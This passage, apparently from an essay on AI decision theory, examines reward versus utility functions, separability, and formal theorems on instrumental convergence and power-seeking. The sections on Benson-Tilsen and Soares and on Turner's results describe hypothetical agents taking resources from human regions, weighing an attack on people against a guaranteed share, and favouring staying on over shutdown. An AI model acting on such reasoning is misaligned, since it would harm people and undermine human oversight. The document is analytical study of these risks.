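and applying this at every step gives the return. The converse also holds, so an agent's preferences satisfy the five axioms exactly when they come from a Markov reward with a discount that may vary between transitions. If every γ(t) is 1, the axiom is equivalent to additivity, and if γ(t) can be any positive number, it is equivalent to memorylessness. The limit of 1 excludes the investor, since doubling her money doubles the importance of everything that follows.

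Reinforcement learning usually uses the same discount γ at every step, though the axioms don't require it. Bowling and colleagues cite an argument by Silviu Pitis that a fixed discount can't capture all the preferences we might consider rational. Even a task that ends needs a discount of 0 at its last step and a positive one before it.

### Whether a rational agent must accept them

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend memorylessness by analogy with prediction. In a Markov decision process, the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, so it seems reasonable that it should also contain everything relevant to comparing futures. But the second claim doesn't follow from the first. The colour of the first bead may determine which bead the agent wants next, even if it reveals nothing about which beads are left. Similarly, a promise can give someone a reason to help on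 Tuesday without affecting whether they can.

The bead agent also loses nothing by violating the axiom. Its preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so no trader can drain its money through a cycle of swaps, and it gets a matching pair whenever it can. The coherence arguments therefore give it no reason to change. Designers do have a practical reason to prefer memoryless goals, as Abel and Ho (2026) emphasise in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. With Markov rewards, an algorithm can calculate the value of each state from the values of the states that follow it, and many standard planning and learning methods depend on this.

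The reward hypothesis also needs the four original axioms, and some goals violate these. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis must reject goals whose parts are incomparable or incommensurable. For example, someone may have no preference between a gain in justice and a gain in mercy, without being indifferent between them. The completeness axiom rules this out, but it is far from obvious that such a person is irrational.

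Goals with a limit built in can violate independence. Suppose a self-driving taxi should make as many trips as possible while keeping expected collisions to at most 2 a year. Plan A gives 500 trips and 1 expected collision, and plan B gives 800 trips and 3, so the taxi prefers A. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the taxi follows its plan or stays in the garage all year. Choosing A then gives 250 expected trips and 0.5 expected collisions, while choosing B gives 400 and 1.5. Both are within the limit, so the taxi now prefers B. Mixing each plan with the same alternative has reversed the taxi's preference, which independence rules out.

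If the coin then sends the taxi out, plan B again means 3 expected collisions, and the taxi abandons the plan it had just chosen. This violates what Bowling and colleagues call sequential consistency, the principle that what serves a goal after some event shouldn't depend on what would have happened if the event had not occurred. They think this principle is much harder to reject than independence. The manager of a large fleet could still defend the limit, because the fleet as a whole has fewer collisions if half the taxis stay in the garage, but this defence doesn't work for a single taxi.

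An agent that puts safety first and uses the number of trips only to break ties violates continuity, because no number of extra trips makes up for any added risk. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that if one drops continuity but keeps the other three axioms and memorylessness, each transition has a list of rewards in order of priority, and a matrix replaces the multiplier m(t). In practice the lower priorities may hardly matter, because nearly everything a taxi does changes the risk of a collision slightly. The agent would then appear to maximise a single reward, safety.

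Goals that penalise risk can violate both independence and the axiom about time. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that receives a first reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose it maximises the mean of its total reward minus λ times the variance. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.25λ. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, so the variance is zero and the score is 1. If λ is above 2, the agent does best to choose the opposite, so it must remember the first reward.

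Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to temporal γ-indifference and suggest adding the missing information to the state. That would give the agent the memory it needs, but the goal would still violate independence, which is a much better reason to call the goal irrational than its dependence on the past. If λ is 3, the agent prefers a total of 1 to a total of 0, yet it would rather have 0 for certain than a fair coin toss between 0 and 1, because the toss scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25.

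### What Markov rewards cannot express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies whether a designer can convey a task to a learning agent through rewards alone. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of histories of a fixed length. Abel and colleagues prove that, in some environments, no Markov reward can express certain tasks of each kind.

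One such task is for Bob to move around a grid always in the same direction. The state is his position, and four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. In a smaller version, Bob moves between two states with two actions in each, and should use a different action in each state. Suppose both acceptable policies are optimal. Then both actions are optimal in each state, so any combination of them is optimal, including using the same action in both states. This is the bead agent's problem, except that here the two choices should differ.

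Some tasks remain inexpressible even if Alice can also choose the discount factor, and some even if she can choose how the environment responds to Bob's actions. A task can also be expressible in each of two environments but need a different reward in each. So if Alice doesn't know which environment Bob will work in, she may be unable to write a suitable reward, even if one exists for each environment.

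Abel and colleagues also tested how common the problem is. Their standard environment had four states and three actions, which allows 81 deterministic policies. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and used linear programming to check whether a suitable reward existed for each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, and was higher when those policies only had to beat all the others and didn't also have to tie with each other.

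These results matter less for predicting what an agent does than for specifying what it should do. Alice can always reward Bob for going north, which is acceptable, but she can't reward all four directions equally and leave the choice to him. Bowling and colleagues dismiss counterexamples in which an acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that Bob never reaches. The two policies produce the same histories, so a preference between them isn't a preference about what happens.

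In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that a single Markov reward can't express most tasks in each of three further classes: tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Keeping an off switch usable is a natural example of a modal goal, so the difficulty with human control described earlier also arises for sums of rewards.

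Using several rewards helps with some of these tasks. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some set of separate Markov rewards. In the two-state task, for example, one reward could count uses of the first action and another uses of the second. If Bob acts once in each state, the acceptable policies are exactly those that total at least 1 on each reward.

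Another remedy is a reward machine, a small memory that changes as events occur and determines the next reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of a miner that carries ore to a market and receives 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, so the machine has to record which ore the miner collected. For the bead agent, it would need only the states "no bead yet", "red" and "blue". This adds to the agent's state only as much of the past as one goal requires.

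No single way of specifying objectives seems to be best. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 and proved that five of them, including reward machines, long-run average rewards and temporal logic formulas, can each express a task that the other four can't. The methods that can express the most are probably too hard to optimise in general. Abel and Ho surveyed eleven kinds of goal language, eight of which can express more than Markov rewards can. They leave open which axioms goals should satisfy, so the reward hypothesis remains conditional on goals obeying the five axioms.

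### Armstrong's partial equivalence

AI safety researchers often use utility functions, while those who train agents use rewards. In *Utility versus Reward function*, Stuart Armstrong asked whether the two are different. He defined a reward as a function of the agent's whole history up to that point, so it needn't be Markov. A utility function assigns a number to each possible world, and a world includes everything the agent does and observes.

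If the number of steps is fixed, rewards and utility functions over histories are equivalent. Adding up the rewards along each history gives a utility function. To get rewards from a utility function, we can choose any policy and calculate, at each step, the expected utility if the agent follows that policy from then on. The reward for each step is the change in this expectation. These rewards add up to the final utility minus a constant, the initial expectation.

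For example, suppose a matching pair has utility 1 for the bead agent and a mixed pair has utility 0. The table gives the rewards when the yardstick is tossing a fair coin at each pick and when it is always picking red.

| Beads | Utility | Rewards with the coin as yardstick | Rewards with "always red" as yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red | 1 | 0, +½ | 0, 0 |
| Red, blue | 0 | 0, −½ | 0, −1 |
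| Blue, red | 0 | 0, −½ | −1, 0 |
| Blue, blue | 1 | 0, +½ | −1, +1 |

The totals in the third column are the utilities minus ½, and those in the last column are the utilities minus 1, so both sets of rewards rank the pairs the same way. With the second yardstick, the agent loses a point if it picks blue first and regains it if it picks blue again. Neither set contradicts the earlier proof, because in both the reward for the second bead depends on the first.

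In an endless run, every bounded reward function with a suitable discount still has an equivalent bounded utility function, but the converse can fail. One reason is that the rewards may have to grow without limit to offset the discount. If step n can change utility by 0.9ⁿ and the discount multiplies that step's reward by 0.5ⁿ, the reward has to be 1.8ⁿ.

Armstrong's counterexample is an agent that chooses between two actions, a and b, forever. Its utility is 1 if it always chooses a and 0 if it ever chooses b. With "always b" as the yardstick, the expected utility is 0 after every history, so every reward is 0 and the agent has no reason to choose a. This shows only that the method can fail when the yardstick is badly chosen. With "always a" as the yardstick and no discounting, the agent loses one point the first time it chooses b, as its utility function requires. The earlier agent that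 wants to press a button infinitely often is a stronger counterexample, because no rewards based on its history can express its goal.

The equivalence also assumes that the agent calculates every expected value exactly. For real agents, Armstrong thought that utility functions are most useful when designers know which outcomes they want, and that rewards are most useful when designers know which local moves are good.

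A commenter on his essay described two worlds, the second with happier people than the first, where the only way to get from the first to the second is to kill everyone and replace them. A utility function that depended only on the present world would favour the replacement. The answer in the thread was that utility can depend on the whole history of states. A Markov reward can also handle this case by penalising the transition.

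### Utility in proportion to time

A commenter on Shah's essay proposed a much narrower sum. The commenter agreed that utility functions over arbitrary histories exclude nothing, but expected an AI's utility function to be about world-states and thought that Yudkowsky had meant this all along. Such an agent could care about its history, but only in proportion to the time it spends in each state. If T(s) is the time spent in state s and c(s) is a fixed value, then

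U = c(s₁)T(s₁) + c(s₂)T(s₂) + …,

which is the visited-states reading without discounting. The commenter believed that functions like this would capture everything people care about and would rescue the argument from Shah's construction.

The proposal excludes the agent that pays to circle three cities, as Ngo's world-state definition did. It also excludes the bead agent, because a mixed pair's value is always halfway between the values of the two matching pairs, so it can't be lower than both.

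But the proposal also excludes a preference for variety. Suppose someone would enjoy a week by the sea and a week in the mountains more than a fortnight in either place. Under the formula, the mixed holiday is worth c(sea) + c(mountains), which can't be more than the value of a fortnight in the better place. The formula also can't represent any goal with diminishing returns to time.

The commenter found it implausible that an agent would prefer an hour in A to an hour in B but ten hours in B to ten hours in A. That reason supports only a weaker condition than the formula, namely that such reversals don't occur. A formula that uses the square root of each T(s) also rules them out, yet it allows an agent to prefer variety. The bead agent never reverses either, since it is indifferent between all red and all blue however many beads it picks.

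Shah replied that his main point was that the argument relies on an intuition of this kind and isn't determined by mathematics. He also doubted that restricting utility to world-states would be enough, unless the states were very coarse and included only features that people care about. The same doubt applies to the formula, because a state that includes a record of the past never occurs twice, so the values c(s) can be chosen to reward any behaviour. The commenter accepted the reply and said that the two of them disagreed about very little.

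## Utility as a sum over places, persons or resources

One can also divide a history by place or by person. Abram Demski proposed covering both by treating utility as a weighted sum of local values, in the forum thread where he and Ngo argued about relativity. The sliding window described earlier then moves over space as well as time.

He preferred this to rewards because people usually assume that an agent observes its reward, but an agent can care about people it will never observe. Ngo replied that if rewards may be unobservable, the reward at each step can be everyone's net happiness at that step. Demski objected much less to this version, but it still needs a single "now" for the whole universe. A window the size of one person doesn't need one, because it never contains two distant events.

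### What the window leaves open

Demski's suggestion does not fix the size of the window, and the class excludes something only if we limit that size in advance. Suppose an agent wants pairs of gloves. If the window is the size of a glove, the sum can't express this goal, because a left glove looks the same whether or not the right one is beside it. A window the size of a drawer is large enough if the gloves are kept together, but not if they are in different houses. With a window as large as the universe, the sum can express every goal, just as it could with a window as long as the whole history.

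The definition must also limit what the weights can depend on. They might depend on location, so that people near the agent count for more. But if a weight can depend on what is happening elsewhere, every utility function again qualifies, because the agent can value one window at 1, weight it by the utility of the whole history, and ignore the other windows.

Demski also gave views with nobody in them a value of "0 (or some other default value)". If the default is c and the number of places is fixed, adding a person with happiness w to an empty place changes the sum by w − c. The default therefore determines which lives are worth adding. For example, adding someone with happiness 4 improves the world if c = 0 but makes it worse if c = 5.

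### Total and average happiness

Demski's example of a sum over persons was utilitarianism, and he mentioned both the total and the average kind. Only the total kind fits. Add a person whose happiness is 4 to each of two small worlds, with the default at 0:

| World | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| One person at 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The same, plus a person at 4 | 14 | 7 |
| One person at 2 | 2 | 2 |
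| The same, plus a person at 4 | 6 | 3 |

The newcomer adds 4 to the total in both worlds, but lowers the average by 3 in the first and raises it by 1 in the second. In a sum of independent local values, only the newcomer's own term changes, so the sum must change by the same amount in both worlds. Rescaling the average doesn't help, because the two changes have opposite signs. One can write the average as a sum in which each person has weight 1/n, where n is the population, but then the weights depend on how many people exist elsewhere.

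If the population is fixed, 1/n is a constant and the two kinds of utilitarianism agree. They can disagree about anything that changes the number of people. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on how good the long-run future could be, estimates that the United States would have more than a billion inhabitants if its fertility rate had never dropped below 4. A total utilitarian could count the move to smaller families as an enormous loss of wellbeing, while an average utilitarian would ask only whether people in the larger population would have been happier on average.

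### What separability demands of an agent

The average fails separability, a condition in the economists' definition of an aggregative function. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains two versions of this condition with a person choosing a flat by size, location and rent. Her preferences are weakly separable if her ranking of two flats that differ in only one of these respects never depends on the other two. They are strongly separable if the same holds for flats that differ in several respects. Suppose that at £500 a month she prefers 50 square metres in the centre to 40 by the beach, but at £400 she prefers the flat by the beach. Her preferences are then not strongly separable, because her ranking of size and location together depends on the rent. The average fails even the weak version, because whether a place is better empty or occupied by someone whose happiness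 is 4 depends on how happy the other person is.

The economist Gérard Debreu showed that strong separability is what a sum requires. Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, gave the proof for preferences that are complete, transitive and continuous. If at least three parts matter to the agent, there are functions V₁, …, Vₙ such that the agent ranks histories by

V₁(part 1) + V₂(part 2) + … + Vₙ(part n)

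exactly when its preferences are strongly separable. With only two parts, a stronger condition has to replace separability. The sum makes an agent much simpler to describe. Ten yes-or-no matters have 1,024 combinations, each of which could need its own utility, but with a sum, twenty numbers are enough.

Another economist, W. M. Gorman, later showed that it isn't necessary to check every group of parts. If two overlapping groups are each separable from everything else, then so are their overlap, their union and the pieces left over. For ten regions in a row, checking that the nine neighbouring pairs are separable is therefore enough to show that all 1,022 possible groups are. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives counterexamples in which the separability isn't strict, which roughly means that an improvement in one part sometimes makes no difference to the whole. For example, an agent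 might multiply the values of its regions. It would never reverse its ranking of what happens on Mars, but it would stop caring about Mars if Earth's value fell to 0, and no sum can represent that.

Debreu's theorem, like the older theories of sums over time, assumes that the parts can be combined in any way. If two regions share a fixed stock of steel, some combinations are impossible, so the theorem requires the agent to have preferences over worlds that could never exist. John Broome warns in his chapter *The Separability Theorems* (2017) that the published proofs rest on an assumption that may be objectionable in some contexts.

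Separability also rules out caring about how the parts compare. A person who wants herself and three friends to be equally happy prefers (2, 2, 2, 2) to (2, 2, 2, 8), but (8, 8, 8, 8) to (8, 8, 8, 2). Whether the fourth person's happiness should be 2 or 8 depends on the other three. The textbook suggests that when preferences fail the condition, the list may have left out something the agent ultimately wants, in this case equality. Adding equality to the list can restore the sum, but it is no longer a sum over persons, because equality isn't located in any one person.

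Debreu's theorem is about choices under certainty, so it allows the agent to care whether misfortunes happen together, as in the earlier example of the two treatments. For persons, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi rules this out under the following assumptions. Suppose that every person and a social planner have preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever every person is. Then the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the persons' utilities. For example, one coin flip might save both of two patients or neither, while another determines which one is saved. Each patient has an even chance of survival either way. If each cares only about their own chance, both are indifferent between the two flips, so the planner must be too.

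Many people think a planner may reasonably prefer one of those coins. Philosophers also dispute what the sum adds up. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi against the objection that his utilities only represent preferences between gambles and have no established connection with well-being. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, asks whether well-being can be added at all. Lengths can be added because laying two rods end to end gives a rod whose length is the sum of theirs. Nebel looks for a comparable way of joining lives, parts of lives or propositions, and finds that each proposal relies on controversial assumptions.

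An AI built only to satisfy people's preferences would be in the position of Harsanyi's planner. Paperclips have no preferences, so an AI that wants paperclips would not be in that position, and a sum over paperclips needs some other justification.

### A theorem about regions and resources

The best-known formal argument that starts from a sum over places is about resources. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned part of Omohundro's informal argument for instrumental convergence into a mathematical model.

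Their universe consists of n regions, each in one of finitely many states. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there, and the region's next state depends only on that action and the region's present state. Regions therefore affect one another only through the agent's pool of resources. "Resources" covers more than matter and energy. A technology counts if having it makes new actions possible. The run ends when the agent halts in every region, and its utility is then

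U(s₁, …, sₙ) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

where sᵢ is the final state of region i. The function is thus a sum over places and also fits the final-state reading of "over states".

The agent is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ is the same for every state of it. The theorems address whether people could live safely in such a region because the AI has no interest in it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action null if it produces no new resources. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that returns all the resources it uses at every step and produces something new at least once. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to build and return it later, but panels satisfy the definition only if they are built and return that energy within a single step.

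If a cheap lunch is available in an indifferent region and needs only resources that some optimal plan leaves idle, their first theorem says that at least one optimal plan takes resources from that region. This is a weak result, since other optimal plans may leave the region alone. The second theorem is stronger. Let u be the best score the agent can get elsewhere without taking anything from the region. Suppose that

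- a cheap lunch in the region supplies everything that some plan for the other regions needs, without using resources which that plan has already committed; and
- that plan scores more than u.

Then every optimal plan takes resources from the region. A plan that uses only null actions in the region gets no resources from it, so it scores at most u elsewhere. The other plan scores more than u, and what happens in the indifferent region doesn't affect the comparison.

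A third theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region. If the region's states differ in value by at most Δ, and the plan scores more than u + Δ elsewhere, every optimal plan still takes resources from the region.

The paper illustrates this condition with a toy example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit. It wants to maximize the number of 1s, weighted by region. Suppose the human region has three bits, all 1, and the only other region has three bits, all 0, and a weight of 1. If the human region has no weight, the agent burns all three human bits, because that gives it enough energy to flip every bit in the other region and score 3. If it left the human region alone, it could score only 1, by burning one 0 to flip another.

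Now let each 1 in the human region be worth w. The third theorem guarantees that the agent burns something there if 3 is greater than 1 + 3w, that is, if w is below ⅔. Direct calculation shows that the agent burns at least one bit there whenever w is below 1, because burning that bit lets it gain a more valuable 1 elsewhere.

A large w isn't very reassuring either, because the agent then protects the 1s and turns 0s into 1s where it can, which helps people only if they want rows of 1s. Forethought describes something similar among human moral views. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences agree about health and poverty, but with unlimited means they would design very different lives.

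Although the utility function is a sum, the agent doesn't treat its regions separately. Suppose the first region contains a 1 that adds 2 to utility, and the second contains a 0 that would add 5 if flipped to a 1. If the agent has nothing else to burn, it burns the first to flip the second. If a third region contains a 0 that would add 3 if flipped, the agent burns that instead and keeps the 1, even though the third region has a higher weight than the first.

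The second theorem doesn't require utility to be a sum. Its proof works for any utility function that ignores the region in question, however it combines the others. Only the third theorem needs an additive split, and only between that region and everything else. The results depend mostly on the other two conditions, that the agent doesn't care how it treats the region and that more resources would raise its score. A goal that includes "and leave the Earth alone" fails the first condition. The twitching robot fails the second if its motor already works perfectly. The forum essay *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* also treats the paper's conclusion as conditional on an assumption about the utility functions.

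Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the theorems mathematically easy and expect them to seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'* is more impressed, and reports that seeing a proof, even in a toy model, made its writer slightly more worried about unfriendly AI. The model's practical use is to identify what an opponent has to deny. Some critics had said that a powerful AI would leave people alone because space contains so much more energy, but in the model they must also show that taking the Earth's resources would use up more than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find that hard to believe, since each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. Similarly, the agent trades with people only while trade brings in more than force would.

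The model assumes that the agent knows exactly what every action will do, finds the best plan without effort, and stands outside the universe it acts on, which makes its own survival awkward to represent. The paper acknowledges that the theorems don't show when an agent of limited ability would start to behave this way. One bundle of resources also counts as larger than another only if it contains everything in the other, so an agent can't use the theorem to choose between a mine and a laboratory. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, raises a general version of this problem. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but doubts that it predicts much, because one can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they bring.

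### The linear utility hypothesis

Alex Mennen, a contributor to the same forum, examined a stronger assumption that he called the linear utility hypothesis. It holds that the value of a person having certain experiences somewhere doesn't depend on what the rest of the universe contains. If one inhabited planet is worth 1 more than nothing, n copies of it are worth n more than nothing. Separability alone gives a sum in which each place can have its own weight. The linear utility hypothesis also makes every copy count equally, and it applies to gambles as well as to certain outcomes.

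Mennen noticed that people often take the hypothesis for granted, and he could find no argument for it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives a reason to have a utility function, but no reason for it to be linear. He then argued that human preferences badly violate the hypothesis. Suppose humanity can either grow into a civilisation of 10¹⁰⁰ happy people for certain, or take a 10% chance of 10¹⁰² with a 90% chance of immediate extinction. The gamble has an expected population of 10¹⁰¹, so under the hypothesis it is ten times as good as the certain option. Mennen thought almost everyone would consider the gamble crazy.

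His second case, which involves no large numbers, is a choice between living out your remaining years normally and repeating the best of them for the same number of years, with your memory of it wiped each time. If a life's value is the sum of the values of its years, the repetition can't be worse, because the best year is at least as good as the average. Yet hardly anyone would choose it, because people care how their experiences relate to one another.

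The third case is Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for $5 and says he has magic powers that will let him use it to help a number of people too large to write down. He can always name a number large enough that a linear agent should pay, however small the chance that he is honest. Mennen concluded from people's refusal that their utility is bounded, meaning that no outcome is worth more than some fixed amount. Yudkowsky had instead defended refusal by arguing that if only one person among n can affect all the others, any given person has a 1/n chance of being that one, so the probability shrinks as fast as the stakes grow.

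Mennen replied that nobody really holds probabilities that small. If the sky split open to confirm the stranger's story, people would begin to believe him, which they couldn't do if they had started with so tiny a probability. He also described a scenario in which all n people are copies of you and all but one die if that one refuses to pay, so a policy of paying matters enormously. Critics answered that a scenario with just as many copies and only ordinary impostors is far more likely. He addressed that objection in *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*.

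Other readers defended the hypothesis. One said that denying it means valuing experiences only for their relation to the rest of humanity, and suggested a compromise with a linear part and a part for relations. He thought that people compare 10¹⁰⁰ with 10¹⁰² as if they were 100 and 102, and said he would tentatively take the gamble. Another reader wanted an extra penalty for extinction, but Mennen replied that a large enough population outweighs any fixed penalty. He also pointed out that one can value an experience for its own sake and still value it less when many similar ones exist.

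The objection about large numbers weakens his first case but doesn't apply to the repeated year. The hypothesis therefore looks wrong as a description of human goals. These examples are not evidence for or against it as a description of an AI's goals, since an AI might be content to repeat a good year.

Mennen was sympathetic to one argument for near-linear utility, though he wasn't convinced of its premise that people can influence only a tiny part of what they value. Suppose utility is the square root of the number of happy people. If nobody else exists, creating 10,000 people is only about three times as good as creating 1,000. If a trillion people already exist, it is almost exactly ten times as good, because the curve is nearly straight over such a small change. An agent with a small influence on a very large world will therefore behave as if its utility were linear even if it isn't.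 The argument doesn't apply to muggers or extinction, because the stakes there aren't small.

### Goals that stop growing with resources

A utility function can grow more slowly than resources in several ways, which affect behaviour differently. Suppose people who control 100 units of resources offer an AI a guaranteed share. The AI could instead try to seize everything, with an even chance of getting all 100 units or none. Let r be the number of units it ends up with.

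| Utility of r units | 10 units for certain | The gamble | Guaranteed share as good as the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| √r | 3.16 | 5 | 25 |
| 1 − 2⁻ʳ | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1 |
| r up to 10, then constant | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The second and third agents are both risk-averse, but only the third's utility has an upper limit. The fourth is satiable, meaning that beyond some point more resources add nothing to its utility. An offer of 10 units is enough to secure peace with the third and fourth agents, but not with the first two.

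If the AI were certain to win, the first three agents in the table would all prefer 100 units to 10, and only the satiable one would have no reason to attack. Risk aversion therefore protects people only while an attack is risky. Similarly, the second condition of the theorem on resources requires only that more resources raise the score, however slightly, so a bounded function that never quite levels off still meets it.

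Boundedness does help when the AI cares a little about people. After 20 units, everything else in the universe is worth less than a millionth to the third agent, so if it values leaving the Earth alone at a millionth, it will do so. The linear agent would override a concern of that size to make one more paperclip.

Diminishing returns also matter when an AI has several goals. In one forum discussion, a participant expected an AI with many goals to be much safer than one with a single goal, and another worried that human values would receive only a small share of the universe. If utility is linear in each goal, that share can be zero. Suppose an AI divides 100 units between x for its own project and y for people. If its utility is x + 0.9y, it puts all 100 into the project. If its utility is √x + 0.9√y, it gives people about 45.

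But a goal can be satiable in each region without being satiable in total. The Bit Universe agent can't improve a region that is already a row of 1s, but it still wants to fix every region it can reach. A separate cap on each of a million planets leaves a million planets to fill, whereas a cap on the total can be reached with one planet. A capped total is no longer a plain sum, because the value of one region depends on how much the others already hold. It needs an outer function applied to the sum, as in the economists' wider definition. The total must also include only what the AI itself brings about. If it included everything in a vast universe, the AI would either be satiated before it did anything or, with a smooth curve, behave as if its utility were linear.

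Even a satiable agent has some reason to acquire more if it is uncertain of keeping what it has. Suppose it needs 10 units of a resource, has them, and puts the chance of losing them at 1%. It gains by acquiring guards and spare units until acquiring more would add more risk than it removes. The theorem's model contains no chance, so this motive doesn't arise there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss a related design from the economist Herbert Simon, an agent that accepts any plan above some threshold instead of looking for the best. They doubt that it would be safe, because it could pass the threshold by building a powerful maximiser to do the work.

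### Infinite sums

Sums run into two problems with infinity. In the first, each possible outcome is finite, but there are infinitely many of them. For example, an agent might toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and create 2ⁿ happy lives if that takes n tosses. Each possible n adds 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected number of lives, so the expectation is infinite. A second gamble that creates one extra life in every case is plainly better, but its expectation is also infinite, so an agent that maximises expected lives can't prefer it. A commenter on Mennen's essay pointed out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes, and that Savage's axioms, which do, always produce bounded utility functions.

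The second problem arises when a single world has infinitely many parts. If every planet in an endless row has a value of 1, the total is infinite, and raising each planet's value to 2 leaves it infinite. Applying a bounded function to the total does not help, because it gives both worlds the same value. If happy planets at +1 alternate with miserable ones at −1, the result depends on the order of counting. Counting along the row gives running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. Counting two happy planets for each miserable one makes the total grow without limit, even though every planet is still counted exactly once. An agent can add up moments in the order they occur, but places in space have no order that it must follow.

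Discounting by distance makes the total finite. If the first planet has weight ½, the second ¼ and so on, the row's total utility is 1 when every planet has utility 1, and 2 when every planet has utility 2. The twentieth planet then has a weight of about one millionth, however many people live there. Two agents with the same concern for people but different home planets would also disagree about what to do.

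A less drastic remedy is to add up only the differences between two options. If an agent can affect just a thousand planets, the rest are the same whatever it does, so their contributions cancel. They wouldn't cancel for an agent that cared about the square root of the total or about the average, so separability is a practical advantage here. The method still fails for an agent whose choices affect infinitely many places, such as whether to start a civilisation that will expand forever.

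## What each class implies about power-seeking

The theorem about regions and resources tests whether a single utility function favours taking resources. Another way to argue that capable agents will seek power is to count utility functions. If gaining power is the best choice under most of the functions in a class, then an agent with unknown goals from that class will probably seek it. Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

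### Counting by permutation

A class usually contains infinitely many utility functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner takes any one function and rearranges its values among the outcomes in every possible way. The resulting functions form an orbit. In his sense, most goals favour an option if, in every orbit, at least as many functions favour it as favour the alternative.

Suppose a robot can shut down, or stay on and move permanently into room A or room B. There are six ways to assign the values 5, 2 and 1 to these three outcomes. Shutdown gets the 5 in two of them, and staying on is best in the other four. Any three different values give the same count, but ties weaken the result. If the values are 1, 1 and 0, shutdown gets a 1 in four of the six assignments and ties with one of the rooms. Staying on is strictly better in only the other two, although shutting down is never strictly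 better.

The paper's theorems concern finite Markov decision processes in which reward depends only on the state. They show that most reward functions favour the larger of two options, where the larger option leads to a part of the environment that contains a copy of everything the smaller one leads to. Containing a copy means, roughly, that renaming some states turns every course of events available after the smaller option into one available after the larger. In the proof, if a reward function makes the smaller option strictly best, swapping the rewards between the smaller part and its copy gives a function that makes the larger option strictly best. Each function that favours the smaller option therefore has its own partner that favours the larger one, so such functions can't be a majority. If the larger part contains n separate copies, each such function has n partners, and the larger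 option is at least as good for n/(n + 1) of the orbit. The two rooms are two copies of the shutdown state, so the fraction is 2/3.

Another theorem covers an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless run. Only the place where it settles affects that average, so under most reward functions it chooses the option with more places to settle.

Turner and colleagues measure a state's power by the reward an optimal agent can expect from that state onward, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

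Seeking power in this sense doesn't mean holding on to it. A commenter gave Turner roughly this example. An agent can wait in a hall forever or go through one of four doors, each of which locks behind it. For a very patient agent, the hall has a power of 5/6 and each room behind a door only ½. Yet staying in the hall is best for only one goal in five. For the rest, the agent does best to walk through a door at once and give up its power. Turner agreed that a sentence in an early version of the paper had suggested otherwise.

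Turner listed other limits. The theorems apply only if the agent follows an optimal policy, the environment is finite and fully visible to it, and the necessary copies exist. Money and social influence don't appear in the theorems, so someone has to show separately that these give an agent more options.

### One agent under three classes

After talking with Wentworth, Turner later realised that the counting works for any agent that assigns utilities to finitely many outcomes and chooses between finite sets of lotteries over them, even outside Markov decision processes. This made it possible to compare classes of utility functions.

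Suppose an agent controls a lamp that can shine red or green, and watches it through a camera. At the start, the agent can either shut down, after which the camera image stays black, or pick a colour at each of three steps. Each outcome's utility is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so every outcome is equally likely to be the best.

| What gets a random value | Candidates for the best outcome if it stays on | Candidates if it shuts down | Probability that staying on is best |
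|---|---|---|---|
| Each colour, added up over the steps | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Each sequence of images (observation history) | 8 | 1 | 8/9 |
| Each sequence of images and button presses (action-observation history) | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |

In the first row, the utility function is state-based. There are still eight ways to stay on, but the best of them keeps to one colour throughout, so only two matter. In the second row, there are 362,880 ways to assign nine different values to the nine histories, and shutdown gets the highest value in 40,320 of them, or one in nine. The third row covers an agent that still presses a red or a green button at each step after shutting down, although neither does anything. The screen is black in all eight cases, but the presses differ, and a utility function in this class can depend on the presses.

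With ten steps instead of three, the second probability rises to 1,024/1,025, while the other two stay the same.

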